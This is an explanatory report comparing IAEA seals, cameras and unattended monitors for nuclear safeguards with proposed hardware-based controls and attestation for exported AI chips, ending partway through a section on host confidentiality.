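# IAEA containment and surveillance compared with hardware-based controls on AI chips

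## What nuclear safeguards monitor and what chip controls try to monitor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors cannot be at every plant all the time, so between visits the agency relies on seals, cameras and unattended sensors, which it calls containment and surveillance (C/S). The United States restricts exports of AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, but it has had no dependable way to learn where a chip goes after the sale. Researchers have therefore proposed location checks, signed reports of use and protected enclosures for the chips, and the US Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. The IAEA has used seals since the 1960s, and its experience may help show what such checks can and cannot do.

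### Safeguards agreements and material accountancy

A safeguards agreement is a treaty in which a state accepts IAEA checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, under what is called a comprehensive agreement. Other agreements cover only listed items or, in the nuclear-weapon states, facilities that the IAEA picks from a list the state offers. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines diversion under a comprehensive agreement as the removal of material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore do not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone intends to build one.

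The basic check is a form of stocktaking called material accountancy. Plant operators record what they hold, receive and ship, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then count and measure the material themselves and compare. In simplified form, the sum they want to close is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should hold 110 kg at the end. If the closing measurement is 109.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Every scale and detector has some error, so the gap does not necessarily mean theft. The IAEA applies a statistical test to see whether measurement error alone could explain it.

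Subtler diversions take more effort to detect. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of checking. Inspectors count fuel assemblies or cans to find out whether a whole item is missing. To find out whether part of an item is missing, they weigh it or measure its radiation, with an accuracy of a few per cent. Small amounts taken over a long period can be detected only by analysing samples in a laboratory, which is typically accurate to better than one per cent.

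Even with that accuracy, plutonium could be diverted from a large plant without being detected. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) considers a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. The fuel is about one per cent plutonium, so the plant handles about 800 kg of plutonium a year. Inventory differences at reprocessing plants are between 0.5 and 1 per cent of throughput, or 4 to 8 kg a year at this plant. The IAEA treats 8 kg as potentially enough for a bomb, and some commercial plants are ten times larger.

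### Continuity of knowledge

Measurement is also slow, and its result can go out of date as soon as the inspector leaves. In 2009 the IAEA made about 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, an average of fewer than four per facility. C/S covers the time between inspections. For example, an inspector measures a drum of plutonium oxide and puts a seal on the lid. If the seal and the drum are intact at the next visit, the inspector can rely on the old measurement instead of repeating it. This unbroken record that a verified item has not changed is called continuity of knowledge. The inspector must check the drum and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal, because someone could remove material through a hole in the drum without breaking the seal.

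C/S supplements accountancy. A seal check gives a yes-or-no result and does not measure how much plutonium is present. A broken seal does not establish that anything has left the drum, since a forklift can break one. The IAEA resolves such anomalies by verifying the material again. In *Containment and Surveillance*, Richter likewise reads the legal texts as giving accountancy the fundamental role and C/S an auxiliary one. An IAEA (2014) document on tailoring safeguards to individual states also keeps accountancy, and its verification in the field, at the core.

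As Richter points out, those texts were written for plants where inspectors could still reach the material. Much of it is now in heavily shielded pipework or in thick-walled casks that operators do not intend to open for periodic stocktaking. The IAEA cannot calculate a probability of detecting diversion where it makes no quantitative measurements, so in practice it relies somewhat more on its seals and cameras. Where re-measurement is difficult, it normally applies two containment and surveillance measures to the same material, so that the record continues if one fails.

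Most IAEA seals are deliberately easy to cut. A seal is *tamper-indicating*, which means that it shows evidence of interference but need not prevent it, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A *tamper-resistant* device, such as a hardened bicycle lock, makes interference difficult. A *tamper-responding* device acts when it detects interference, like a cash box that sprays dye over the banknotes when forced open. A device can have one or more of these properties. For example, a bicycle lock resists tampering but may show no trace of having been picked. Evidence is usually enough for the IAEA because an inspector will come to look at it and the state has agreed to answer questions. A chip that no inspector visits may need to resist the attack or respond to it.

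### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

How often the IAEA must check nuclear material depends on how much a state would need for a weapon and how fast it could use it. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive device could be made. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal bomb components, assuming it had already built the workshops and tested everything else.

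The IAEA derived its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, from these estimates. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of its glossary, which Cochran quotes.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
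| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on these goals. A yearly visit suits a store of low-enriched uranium, but at a store of separated plutonium it could come eleven months too late, so the IAEA plans interim checks there. The equipment must work for the whole interval between visits. Richter gives the example of a device that must run without failure during an inspector's three-month absence. The IAEA can accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material, and in the early 2000s it began to draw up separate plans for individual states. At the smallest facilities, the standard agreement allows no more than one routine inspection a year.

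An advisory group proposed the original values for these numbers in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and the IAEA accepted them as such. Cochran considers the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium too high by a factor of about eight. He finds the conversion time for metal reasonable, since by his estimate Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But such a short conversion time makes a one-month timeliness goal hard to defend. He also argues that a month is too short for diplomats to stop a state that has been caught. The IAEA has not always met even these goals. Of 276 facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material in 2000, it fully met the quantity goal at 88 per cent, according to FDD (2017), and the timeliness goals for such material at 85 per cent.

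Still, the goals give inspectors a standard for judging a missed visit or a failed camera. AI chips have no agreed equivalent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a treaty might cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but only as an example of what states could agree. Its timeliness goal is to detect violations before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, but it sets no specific time limit. A US executive order once required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the rule was domestic and counted the computation used rather than the chips a developer held.

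The work a group of chips can do is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each times the hours they run. Half as many chips running for twice as long can do about the same work, if the task allows it. No fixed number of missing chips can therefore serve as a threshold the way 8 kg of plutonium does. Any number governments did choose would also become outdated. The think tank CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given AI capability.

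### AI chips, export controls and device keys

AI chips are an appealing target for controls partly because they are few and expensive compared with other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) puts high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A handful of companies design and fabricate them, mostly in the United States and allied countries. Developers of the most capable models link many together, in some cases more than 100,000. Data and algorithms can be copied easily, but a chip, like a nuclear fuel assembly, can be in only one place at a time.

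Export controls are national rules that forbid sellers from shipping certain goods abroad or require them to get a licence first. The US Department of Commerce imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to CNAS in December 2024, exporters checked their buyers against a government blacklist, which a smuggler could get round by setting up a new shell company for a few thousand dollars. In one reported case, a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The inspectors had no continuity of knowledge after the inspection.

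Engineers propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report or restrict where or how somebody uses it. Most of them rely on a device key, a secret number that the manufacturer places in each chip. The manufacturer also keeps a record of a matching public number. To check a chip's identity, a verifier (perhaps a government office or the chip maker) sends it a new random number. The chip uses its key to compute a signature on that number, and the verifier tests the signature against the public record. Old signatures can't be reused because the random number changes every time, and the key never leaves the chip.

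Attestation extends the same procedure from checking a chip's identity to checking its condition. The chip signs a statement about itself, such as a digital fingerprint of its controlling software, and the verifier compares this with the approved version. Google uses the technique to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, according to CNAS. The signature establishes only that something with access to the key produced the statement. It does not reveal who owns the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine pass for that chip. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms of this sort generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A buyer who wants to cheat has both the resources and the access.

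### The nuclear comparison

Wasil and colleagues make the comparison with a future treaty in mind. They list ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, ten in all, and look for precedents in other fields. For example, they cite the IAEA's use of satellite images as a precedent for spotting data centres from above. Their list also includes tracking chips and having chips report their own use, but they caution that nobody has yet established how well some hardware methods work in practice. O'Gara and colleagues, who are also partly concerned with international agreements, refer more briefly to past limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. CNAS is concerned mainly with export controls and takes its examples from computing, such as the iPhone's security module. Unlike a state that signs a treaty, someone who buys smuggled chips has not consented to monitoring.

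Taken by function, the main chip proposals pair up with IAEA instruments as follows.

| Chip proposal | IAEA instrument | Common function |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity, from a device key | A seal's identity, from its number and unique markings | To show that this is the original and not a substitute |
| Signed usage reports | Unattended monitors | To record activity while no inspector is present |
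| Protected chip enclosures | Tamper-indicating enclosures | To reveal that somebody has reached the inside |
| Audits of data centres and records | Inspections | To compare the host's claims with what is there |

"Host" here means the state, operator or owner on whose premises the monitored item stands. Location checks fit the table less well. Their closest nuclear equivalent is probably a seal that ties a storage cask to an immovable object. Such a seal can show that the cask has not been moved, but it cannot help to find a cask that has. Proposals to make a chip slow down or stop without a valid licence have no counterpart in C/S, since no IAEA seal or camera can shut down a reactor.

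Five questions help to compare one monitoring arrangement with another:

1. What is the protected item?
2. Who holds it?
3. Who controls the monitoring device?
4. What does an alarm show?
5. What follows an alarm?

The arrangements for monitoring a drum of plutonium oxide are fairly settled. The operator holds the plutonium, and the IAEA controls the seal, though it sometimes shares equipment with the operator or the state. If the seal is broken, there is a gap in the record, and inspectors verify the contents. If the state's explanations do not satisfy the IAEA, it can seek a special inspection, and its Board of Governors can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The buyer of an exported AI chip holds the chip and usually the monitoring device too, since the two may be the same piece of silicon. A missed reply to a location check could mean smuggling or a faulty network cable. Someone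 would have to visit the site to find out, and under export controls alone, no safeguards agreement gives them access.

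## Seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's equipment handbook treats a seal as one part of a system that also includes a container, such as a drum of plutonium oxide, and the wire that holds its lid closed. The ends of the wire meet inside the seal. Inspectors also seal doors, hatches, valves, and the agency's own cameras and instruments.

Inspectors check a seal's identity (whether it is the one they attached) and its integrity (whether anyone has opened it since). Checking integrity alone would not reveal that someone had cut the seal and replaced it with a good copy. Most IAEA seals therefore carry a random pattern that is easy to photograph and hard to reproduce.

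### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's most common seal is about the size of a coin and consists of a copper and brass cap that snaps onto a base. The agency began using it in 1966, and according to Richter it is a modified version of a seal from the US Internal Revenue Service.

At IAEA headquarters in Vienna, staff scratch the inside of each metal cap seal and smear solder on it, then photograph the result, as Heidi Smartt of the US weapons laboratory Sandia explained to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Each seal also has a number. At the plant, the inspector passes a multistrand wire around the item or through a hasp, brings the ends into the base and snaps the cap shut. This is quick, which matters because the inspector may be standing close to radioactive material. The seal then needs no attention until an inspector comes back, months or years later.

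On that visit the inspector examines the drum and the wire, cuts the wire, puts a new seal on the drum, and takes the old one away. In Vienna, staff open the old seal and compare its scratches and solder with the earlier photograph. They also look and feel for signs of tampering.

If the pattern matches and nothing looks wrong, the earlier measurement of the plutonium remains valid. If the wire was already broken or the pattern is different, the IAEA has to verify the contents again. A host would find a different pattern much harder to explain than a broken wire, because a seal cannot be swapped by accident.

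The main drawback is delay, because the inspector has normally left the plant before anyone in Vienna opens the seal. If the pattern turns out not to match, the new seal has only been securing whatever was in the drum on the day of the visit. Sending the seal to Vienna also uses up part of the one-month timeliness goal for unirradiated plutonium.

The examination also costs more than the seal. Smartt put the materials at about a dollar, but said that the work in Vienna occupies about two staff. With some 18,000 seals a year, each would examine about 9,000, or roughly forty every working day. She called the examination "relatively subjective". A seal must record access in a "permanent and unambiguous manner", according to the definition in *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a collection of documents from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Damage to a metal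 cap may well be permanent, but whether it is unambiguous depends partly on the examiner.

### Seals that inspectors can check on site

The COBRA seal replaces the metal wire with a loop of many plastic optical fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the strands, roughly at random. Light sent through the loop comes out as a pattern of bright and dark spots. The inspector photographs the pattern immediately after installation and again at the next visit, and compares the two pictures on site. To hide a cut, someone would need to rejoin the strands so that the same spots lit up. The newer COBRA V also has reflective metal particles in its plastic body, which appear in the same picture and make the seal harder to counterfeit.

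COBRA seals take longer to install than metal caps, and radiation can affect them. They also cost about a hundred dollars each, according to the Sandia researchers. The IAEA has used far fewer COBRA seals than metal caps.

To seal containers of spent fuel under water, the IAEA uses a special bolt that replaces one of the ordinary bolts in the lid. It contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a part that breaks if someone tries to remove the bolt. The inspector sends ultrasonic pulses through the bolt and compares the reflections with those recorded at installation. The discs still identify the bolt after the breakable part has broken, so the inspector can tell a broken original from a substitute. These bolts are insensitive to radiation and can last for decades.

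The Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) is the IAEA's replacement for the metal cap. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched into its surfaces, and it needs no tools or batteries. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, the inspector attaches the seal, enters its location in a portable reader, and takes three reference photographs through a special lens. The photographs go to Vienna. At a later visit, the inspector takes new photographs and compares them with the originals on site. The reader also logs who attached and checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA used to track this by hand.

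*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, a 2021 paper by IAEA staff (Enders, Baird and colleagues), gives faster results as one reason for the change. An inspector who finds a suspicious seal can now examine the drum and question the operator on the same visit. But the decisive comparison, which used to take place in the IAEA's own building, now takes place inside the host's plant on a portable reader. The IAEA therefore has to protect the readers and their software about as carefully as the seals, since a compromised reader could accept a counterfeit.

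Replacing the old seals is taking years. The IAEA produced the first new seals for pilot use in 2022 and planned to expand from 2023. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) still describes the new seal as gradually replacing the old one.

### Electronic seals

A passive seal shows that someone opened it between two visits, but not when. The IAEA uses electronic seals, which log each opening, on doors that plant staff must open from time to time. The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. If someone opens the loop, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. The inspector can compare these records with the work that the operator declared.

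The seal's fibre-optic loop can be more than a kilometre long. An attacker might try to cut the fibre and insert a bypass in the eighth of a second or so between two pulses. The light travels in a strand only 9 micrometres across, and when the IAEA published its handbook in 2011, it knew of no way to splice the strand that quickly.

The seal is identified by secret keys rather than by scratches or spots. It uses the keys to authenticate and encrypt its messages, which a dedicated reader checks. To steal the keys, an attacker would have to get into the housing. Small switches detect when someone opens it, and a foil of fine wires lining the inside detects drilling. In either case the seal erases its keys and becomes unusable, which makes it tamper-responding as well as tamper-indicating. Erasing the keys does not protect the plutonium, but it prevents the attacker from using them in a counterfeit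 seal that would falsely indicate that no one had tampered with it.

The seal needs power to erase its keys, and an attacker could try to cut that power first, so the designers added an emergency battery that lasts about ten years. The ordinary batteries last about two years and sit in an outer compartment, so IAEA staff can change them without opening the protected part.

Because the seal keeps its own record, plant staff can attach it without an inspector present, as long as IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. The IAEA can also read it remotely or connect it to a surveillance camera. These functions make electronic seals expensive, with Sandia's researchers putting the price at up to a few thousand dollars each.

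Electronic seals also become obsolete faster than copper and brass ones. The IAEA's first electronic seal, VACOSS, dates from the late 1970s and could store only ten openings and closings. By 1998 the IAEA wanted room for a thousand events. The manufacturer eventually stopped supporting VACOSS, and EOSS replaced it. The IAEA is now replacing EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

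The new seal's name probably refers to its cryptography. EOSS uses a cipher in which the seal and its reader share a secret, so someone could steal it from either. In an asymmetric system, the secret stays in the seal and the reader holds only a public key. The IAEA already preferred such a system in its 1998 requirements.

### Numbers of seals in use

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals of all types in 2021, and more than 17,000 of them were passive, according to Wagman. The IAEA reported totals of 25,600 for 2022 and 26,000 for 2023. These yearly totals count seals verified, not seals in place on any given day, since one seal may stay on a cask for years while inspectors read another several times.

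The total has changed little since 2009, when inspectors removed 19,662 seals for verification and checked another 8,532 on site. On-site checks made up about 30 per cent of that year's total, a share that should rise as the FVPS replaces the metal cap.

Figures for individual types are older. The table uses the approximate yearly numbers that Richter gave in 2013.

| Seal | What carries its identity | What shows an opening | Where the IAEA verifies it | Scale of use |
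|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder inside the cap | Cut wire, damage or a pattern that does not match | Vienna | About 18,000 a year |
| COBRA | Pattern of light from partly cut fibres; reflective particles in COBRA V | Cut loop or changed pattern | On site | About 1,200 a year |
| EOSS | Secret keys | Log of interruptions to the light; erased keys | On site or remotely | Its predecessor, VACOSS: about 1,500 a year |
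| FVPS | Pattern etched into the surfaces | Damage or a difference from the reference photographs | On site | Pilot use in 2022; still replacing the metal cap in 2025 |

### The sealed container

An attacker can bypass every seal in the table by cutting a hole in the container, and a careful one could weld the piece back in and paint over the join. Richter therefore considers the container no less important than the seal, and says the problem still lacked sufficient attention in 2013.

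The difficulty arises partly because plant operators own the containers that hold nuclear material. The IAEA can choose a secure design for the cabinets that house its own instruments, but operators choose the drums, casks and vaults, and they use many different kinds. An inspector has to vouch for a container that the operator specified, bought and had sole access to between visits.

One solution is to record the container's surface in the same way as the pattern on a seal. The IAEA has a laser system that scans part of a container and maps its dents, pits, cracks and corrosion in three dimensions. Inspectors compare the map with an earlier one to see whether anyone has cut and rewelded the surface. In 2024 they used the system on casks of spent fuel in Canada, and the IAEA was also testing it at a storage site in Romania. Richter lists another method, which measures how the metal responds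 to magnetic fields and electric currents, especially at the welds. Drilling, plugging or rewelding changes the response.

The IAEA can also monitor the space around the containers. Its laser curtain detects anything that enters a defined area, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask in a store individually, but they then depend on the curtain working all the time. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed these curtains at five facilities in four states.

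### Weaknesses and precautions

The IAEA has an independent body assess every sealing system it authorises, as well as its unattended monitoring systems, for weaknesses. Specialists elsewhere also study how to defeat seals. In 2002, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote an analysis of vulnerability results for tags and seals.

The IAEA's changes to its seals also indicate where it saw room for attack. An attacker could leave the metal cap seal intact, cut its wire, and splice the wire back together. Around 2011 the IAEA was preparing an electromagnetic probe to find such splices. It was also working on a laser reading of the seal's surface to make counterfeits easier to detect and reduce errors by human examiners. The reflective particles in COBRA V and the switch from VACOSS to EOSS also made forgery harder. Attackers have had half a century to look for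 a flaw in the metal cap, which is a reason to retire it even if nobody has caught a state defeating it.

The Sandia researchers wanted to leave less to the examiner's judgement. Their experimental seal contains coloured beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that irreversibly turns dark brown when exposed to air. If someone damages the seal or pulls out the wire, a stain starts to spread, usually within the hour. The mixture of colours gives each seal a random pattern. In the interview with Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers stressed that the IAEA is not a customer, although they worked from its published requirements.

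A more robust device is not necessarily more secure. The IAEA reported availability above 99.9 per cent for its electronic seals, cameras and other field systems in the year to June 2025. It calculates this figure by comparing the number of system failures with the number of uses, so a successfully counterfeited seal would count as working.

To guard against such undetected failures, the IAEA applies two measures where re-measurement is difficult. In 2024–25, for example, it approved a dual system for a dry store in Brazil. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting past a seal unnoticed and a fully independent one-in-ten chance of getting past a camera, the chance of getting past both would be one in a hundred. Using two seals of the same type on one lid would help much less, since a person who had learned to defeat one could defeat the other. The real probabilities are unknown, so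 the calculation only shows why the IAEA wants measures that do not fail for the same reason.

Choosing which seals to check at random also gives some protection to those the inspector has no time to check. Suppose a store has 100 sealed drums and an inspector can check 20. If the operator knows in advance which 20, the other 80 are unprotected. If the inspector chooses at random and somebody has tampered with ten drums, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 90 per cent. With only one such drum, it is 20 per cent. Both figures assume that the inspector recognises every tampered seal. If the inspector recognised only half of them, the chance of finding the single drum would fall to 10 per cent.

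Seals that inspectors can verify on site suit random sampling, because the inspector gets the result immediately and can extend the check if something looks wrong. The IAEA considers better randomisation and newer technology key to keeping safeguards effective within its budget. These measures don't help if a host country cuts the seals and expels the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002.

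## Cameras and unattended monitors in nuclear facilities

Seals work best on containers that nobody needs to open. In a spent-fuel pond or an enrichment plant, staff routinely move nuclear material, so the IAEA uses cameras and unattended sensors to record what they do. According to an IAEA bulletin, the agency has about 275 inspectors who regularly work in the field, covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

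### The surveillance camera

The IAEA started with commercial film cameras and had about 60 optical systems by early 1976. Richter recounts that inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs. One Minolta model held 7,200 frames, so at one picture every 20 minutes it ran out of film after 100 days. Videotape followed, and then digital cameras. The IAEA repeatedly looked for a commercial system it could use unchanged, but found none that was secure enough and could run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions.

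The IAEA commissioned its own design, the next generation surveillance system (NGSS), to begin replacing its older digital cameras in 2012. The image sensor, critical electronics and secret keys sit together in a sealed core inside a tamper-indicating housing, and an active mechanism detects attempts to get into the core. People other than the IAEA can replace parts outside the core, and the images can still be trusted.

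The camera signs and encrypts its images. The signature lets the IAEA check which camera took them and whether anyone has altered them since. The camera stores the images itself or passes them to a separate storage unit in the plant. If the state has agreed to remote transmission, the images go to the IAEA through an encrypted internet or satellite connection. Otherwise an inspector collects them at the next visit.

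The cameras normally run on the plant's electricity, so they need backup power. The NGSS has long-lasting batteries. Among the older systems, one that served up to six cameras could continue for about 48 hours after a power cut, and a portable model ran on batteries alone for up to 100 days. The plant usually supplies the lighting too. Because an authentic picture can still be useless if it was taken in the dark, the IAEA developed a battery-powered backup lamp.

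### How often the camera takes a picture

The cameras take still pictures rather than continuous video, which saves battery power and makes the record easier to review. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, gives intervals between pictures from one second to ten minutes or more. Enrichment plants need frequent pictures, but the intervals can be longer in a storage area, where moving anything may require a crane.

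According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, a camera should record at least two images of any item being moved, because a single image would not show its direction. If the camera records images at a fixed interval, that interval must be "significantly shorter than the fastest removal time".

Suppose a cask takes at least 30 minutes to cross the camera's view. A camera that takes a picture every 10 minutes will then record the movement at least three times. An interval of 15 minutes would just satisfy the two-image rule, but one lost picture would leave the inspector unable to tell which way the cask moved. The table compares several intervals, based on a memory card from one of the older digital cameras, which held 150,000 images.

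| Interval | Minimum pictures of a 30-minute movement | Time to fill the card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,800 | 42 hours |
| 1 minute | 30 | 104 days |
| 10 minutes | 3 | nearly 3 years |
| 15 minutes | 2 | just over 4 years |
| 20 minutes | 1 | nearly 6 years |

The calculation depends on the fastest possible movement, not the usual one. If the operator found a way to move the cask in 12 minutes, the 10-minute camera might record it only once. An 8-minute movement that began at a random moment would have a one-in-five chance of fitting between two pictures. Somebody who knew exactly when the camera took its pictures could avoid being recorded every time. Some of the old Minolta cameras could vary their intervals at random, which made the timing harder to exploit.

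The camera can also take a picture when something in its view changes, or when another sensor or an electronic seal sends it a signal. Richter reports that this can reduce the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. However, the camera does not photograph movements too slight to set off the trigger. The IAEA therefore treats the trigger settings as sensitive and encrypts commands that might reveal them.

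Inspectors still have to review the pictures. One camera with a 10-minute interval takes about 13,000 in 90 days, and 1,400 such cameras would take some 18 million. Review software picks out the scenes in which something moved, and the inspector compares those with the operator's reports. In 2025 the IAEA reported that it had authorised image analysis based on deep learning at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It says this substantially reduces reviewing time. If the software misses a removal of material, inspectors may never look at the pictures that show it.

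Somebody has to review a camera's pictures before they can reveal anything, however often the camera takes them. Remote transmission can shorten the delay, but according to the handbook, reviews of the images themselves are weeks apart, with the interval depending on the arrangements with the facility.

### Following spent fuel to a storage silo

Cameras cannot distinguish a cask full of spent fuel from an empty one, so the IAEA also uses radiation detectors. It combines the two along the route that fuel takes out of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design whose operators replace fuel bundles several times a day while the reactor runs. A typical CANDU reactor has around 20 IAEA sensors.

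At the reactor face, a monitor continuously measures neutrons and gamma rays and registers each discharge of irradiated fuel. Background radiation rises in proportion to the reactor's power, so the monitor also records the power level. Farther along, a bundle counter uses several narrowly aimed gamma detectors. The order in which they respond shows the direction of travel, and the counter can register two bundles moving together, as they normally do. The IAEA also puts simple yes-or-no detectors at openings off the normal route, where irradiated fuel should never pass.

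The fuel then cools in a pond for about five years, under camera surveillance. The operator moves it to dry storage in a heavy cask fitted with a battery-powered neutron detector, which records the radiation level during the journey to show that nobody has altered the contents. At the storage site, two gamma detectors stand at different heights in a tube beside the silo. The order in which the fuel passes them shows whether it is moving down or up. Once the silo is full, inspectors replace the detectors with seals, and a welded cover closes the top.

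To check a transfer, the inspector compares these records with the operator's declaration. If the operator declares that it moved six baskets of fuel on a Tuesday, the pond cameras should show the casks leaving that day, the neutron readings should stay steady during the drive, and the silo detectors should register six baskets going down and none coming up. The inspector would need an explanation for a seventh passage at the silo or a drop in the neutron reading partway through the drive. When a radiation reading changes, the inspector can look up the photographs from that moment to see the cause. To hide a removal, somebody would have to produce false but consistent records from the cameras and several radiation detectors.

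The IAEA has a version of its unattended monitoring system for spent fuel shipped by rail. It combines radiation detectors and cameras with a satellite positioning receiver, and it can run for more than a week without recharging.

### Measuring enrichment with temperature and pressure

In a centrifuge plant, uranium flows through pipes as uranium hexafluoride gas. The concern is more that the operator will enrich it beyond the declared level than that somebody will remove it. In 2015 the IAEA developed an online enrichment monitor, which measures the gas inside the pipes.

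A gamma detector on the pipe measures the amount of uranium-235. This is not enough by itself, because a stronger signal could mean more highly enriched gas or simply more gas. Pressure and temperature sensors settle which it is, since the amount of gas in a given length of pipe is roughly proportional to its pressure divided by its absolute temperature. In simplified form:

enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe ÷ total uranium in the pipe

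Suppose the operator declares 4 per cent enrichment and the gamma signal rises by half. If the pressure has also risen by half and the temperature is unchanged, the enrichment is still 4 per cent. If neither has changed, the enrichment is now 6 per cent, and the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. The monitor can calculate the enrichment continuously and store the result or transmit it to the IAEA.

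The IAEA can also use temperature sensors to check the power of a research reactor. It measures the flow of cooling water and how much the water warms up. If 100 kg of water a second leaves the reactor 10 °C warmer than it entered, the reactor is producing about 4.2 megawatts. More heat than the operator declared could mean that the reactor has been making plutonium. This method does not depend on radiation, which is useful because operators of research reactors often rearrange the core, changing the radiation around it.

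### Trusting an instrument in the host's building

All these instruments spend months at a time in buildings that the host controls. Their digital signatures show where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it. A time stamp or counter inside the signed record prevents anyone from passing off old images of an inactive scene as new ones.

A signature cannot show that the scene in front of the lens was real. If somebody fixed a photograph of a full storage hall in front of the camera, the camera would sign pictures of that photograph. To counter this, the handbook lists a laser rangefinder, then under development. The rangefinder would presumably detect the trick because the photograph would be much closer than the far wall of the hall. Overlapping cameras and radiation detectors also make this deception harder.

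Radiation and pressure sensors have a similar weakness in the cables that connect them to the computer. Someone who fed a false signal into a cable would get a correctly signed false reading. The IAEA therefore protects the whole path. In the enrichment monitor, all the components sit in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, with a paint that shows tampering. For most unattended systems, the computer, data recorder and reserve power supply sit in a tamper-indicating cabinet. An IAEA infographic describes the recorded data as a log of activities in the facility, which the agency can collect remotely or leave in the cabinet for an inspector.

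Before installation, the IAEA runs each unattended system on simulated signals at its headquarters for at least 90 days, which was about the time between inspectors' visits when the agency published the handbook. A system that fails during this test is easy to repair, but one that fails beside a reactor may leave a gap of several weeks in the monitoring data.

The IAEA also collects *state-of-health* data, which describe the instrument rather than the nuclear material. These data include battery level, temperature, remaining storage, faults and signs of tampering. A data centre in Vienna collects them every night from remotely connected systems, and technicians normally review them daily. The technicians can often correct a fault without travelling, sometimes before any data are lost.

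State-of-health data also help inspectors interpret an uneventful record, because a detector that has registered no fuel may have had none to detect or may have stopped working. Partly for this reason, an older enrichment monitor sends a state-of-health message twice a day. It also sends an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low-enriched. An attacker who learned that the backup battery had failed could take advantage by cutting the main power, so the IAEA keeps such information encrypted until someone has repaired the fault.

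### Equipment shared with the operator

The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with the operator, the state or a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, because two sets of cameras in one hall would cost more and get in the way. In 2024–25, state and regional authorities supplied the IAEA with cameras and related hardware for joint use. At one plutonium plant, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that measure material in the process area, and the IAEA uses the readings under special authentication arrangements.

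When inspectors share an instrument with the party under inspection, that party may own or maintain it and could falsify its data. The Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) reduces this risk with public-key signatures, which let an operator check an image without being able to forge one.

The IAEA generally does not give individual states detailed information from its own equipment, though the head of its safeguards department can approve exceptions case by case. Under a system the IAEA introduced in 2009, the operator or state authority must first submit an encrypted declaration of what happened at the plant. The system releases the IAEA's data only after the declaration passes automatic checks, because an operator who saw the data first could write a declaration to match.

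Precise measurements are also sensitive because an operator could exploit a known error in them. One IAEA instrument measures the plutonium in a sealed canister with an uncertainty of less than 0.85 per cent, or up to 85 g in a canister holding 10 kg. If an operator learned that the instrument was reading high by that much, it could take 85 g from each canister and still declare a figure that matched the reading. About 95 canisters would yield 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity. Laboratory samples should eventually reveal such a pattern, but according to the handbook, the IAEA may need to keep the data confidential until it has recalibrated the instrument.

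### What the host wants to keep secret

A camera in an enrichment plant may photograph equipment that the company regards as a trade secret, and a flow meter can reveal how well a process works. The host state may fear that this information will reach competitors or other governments.

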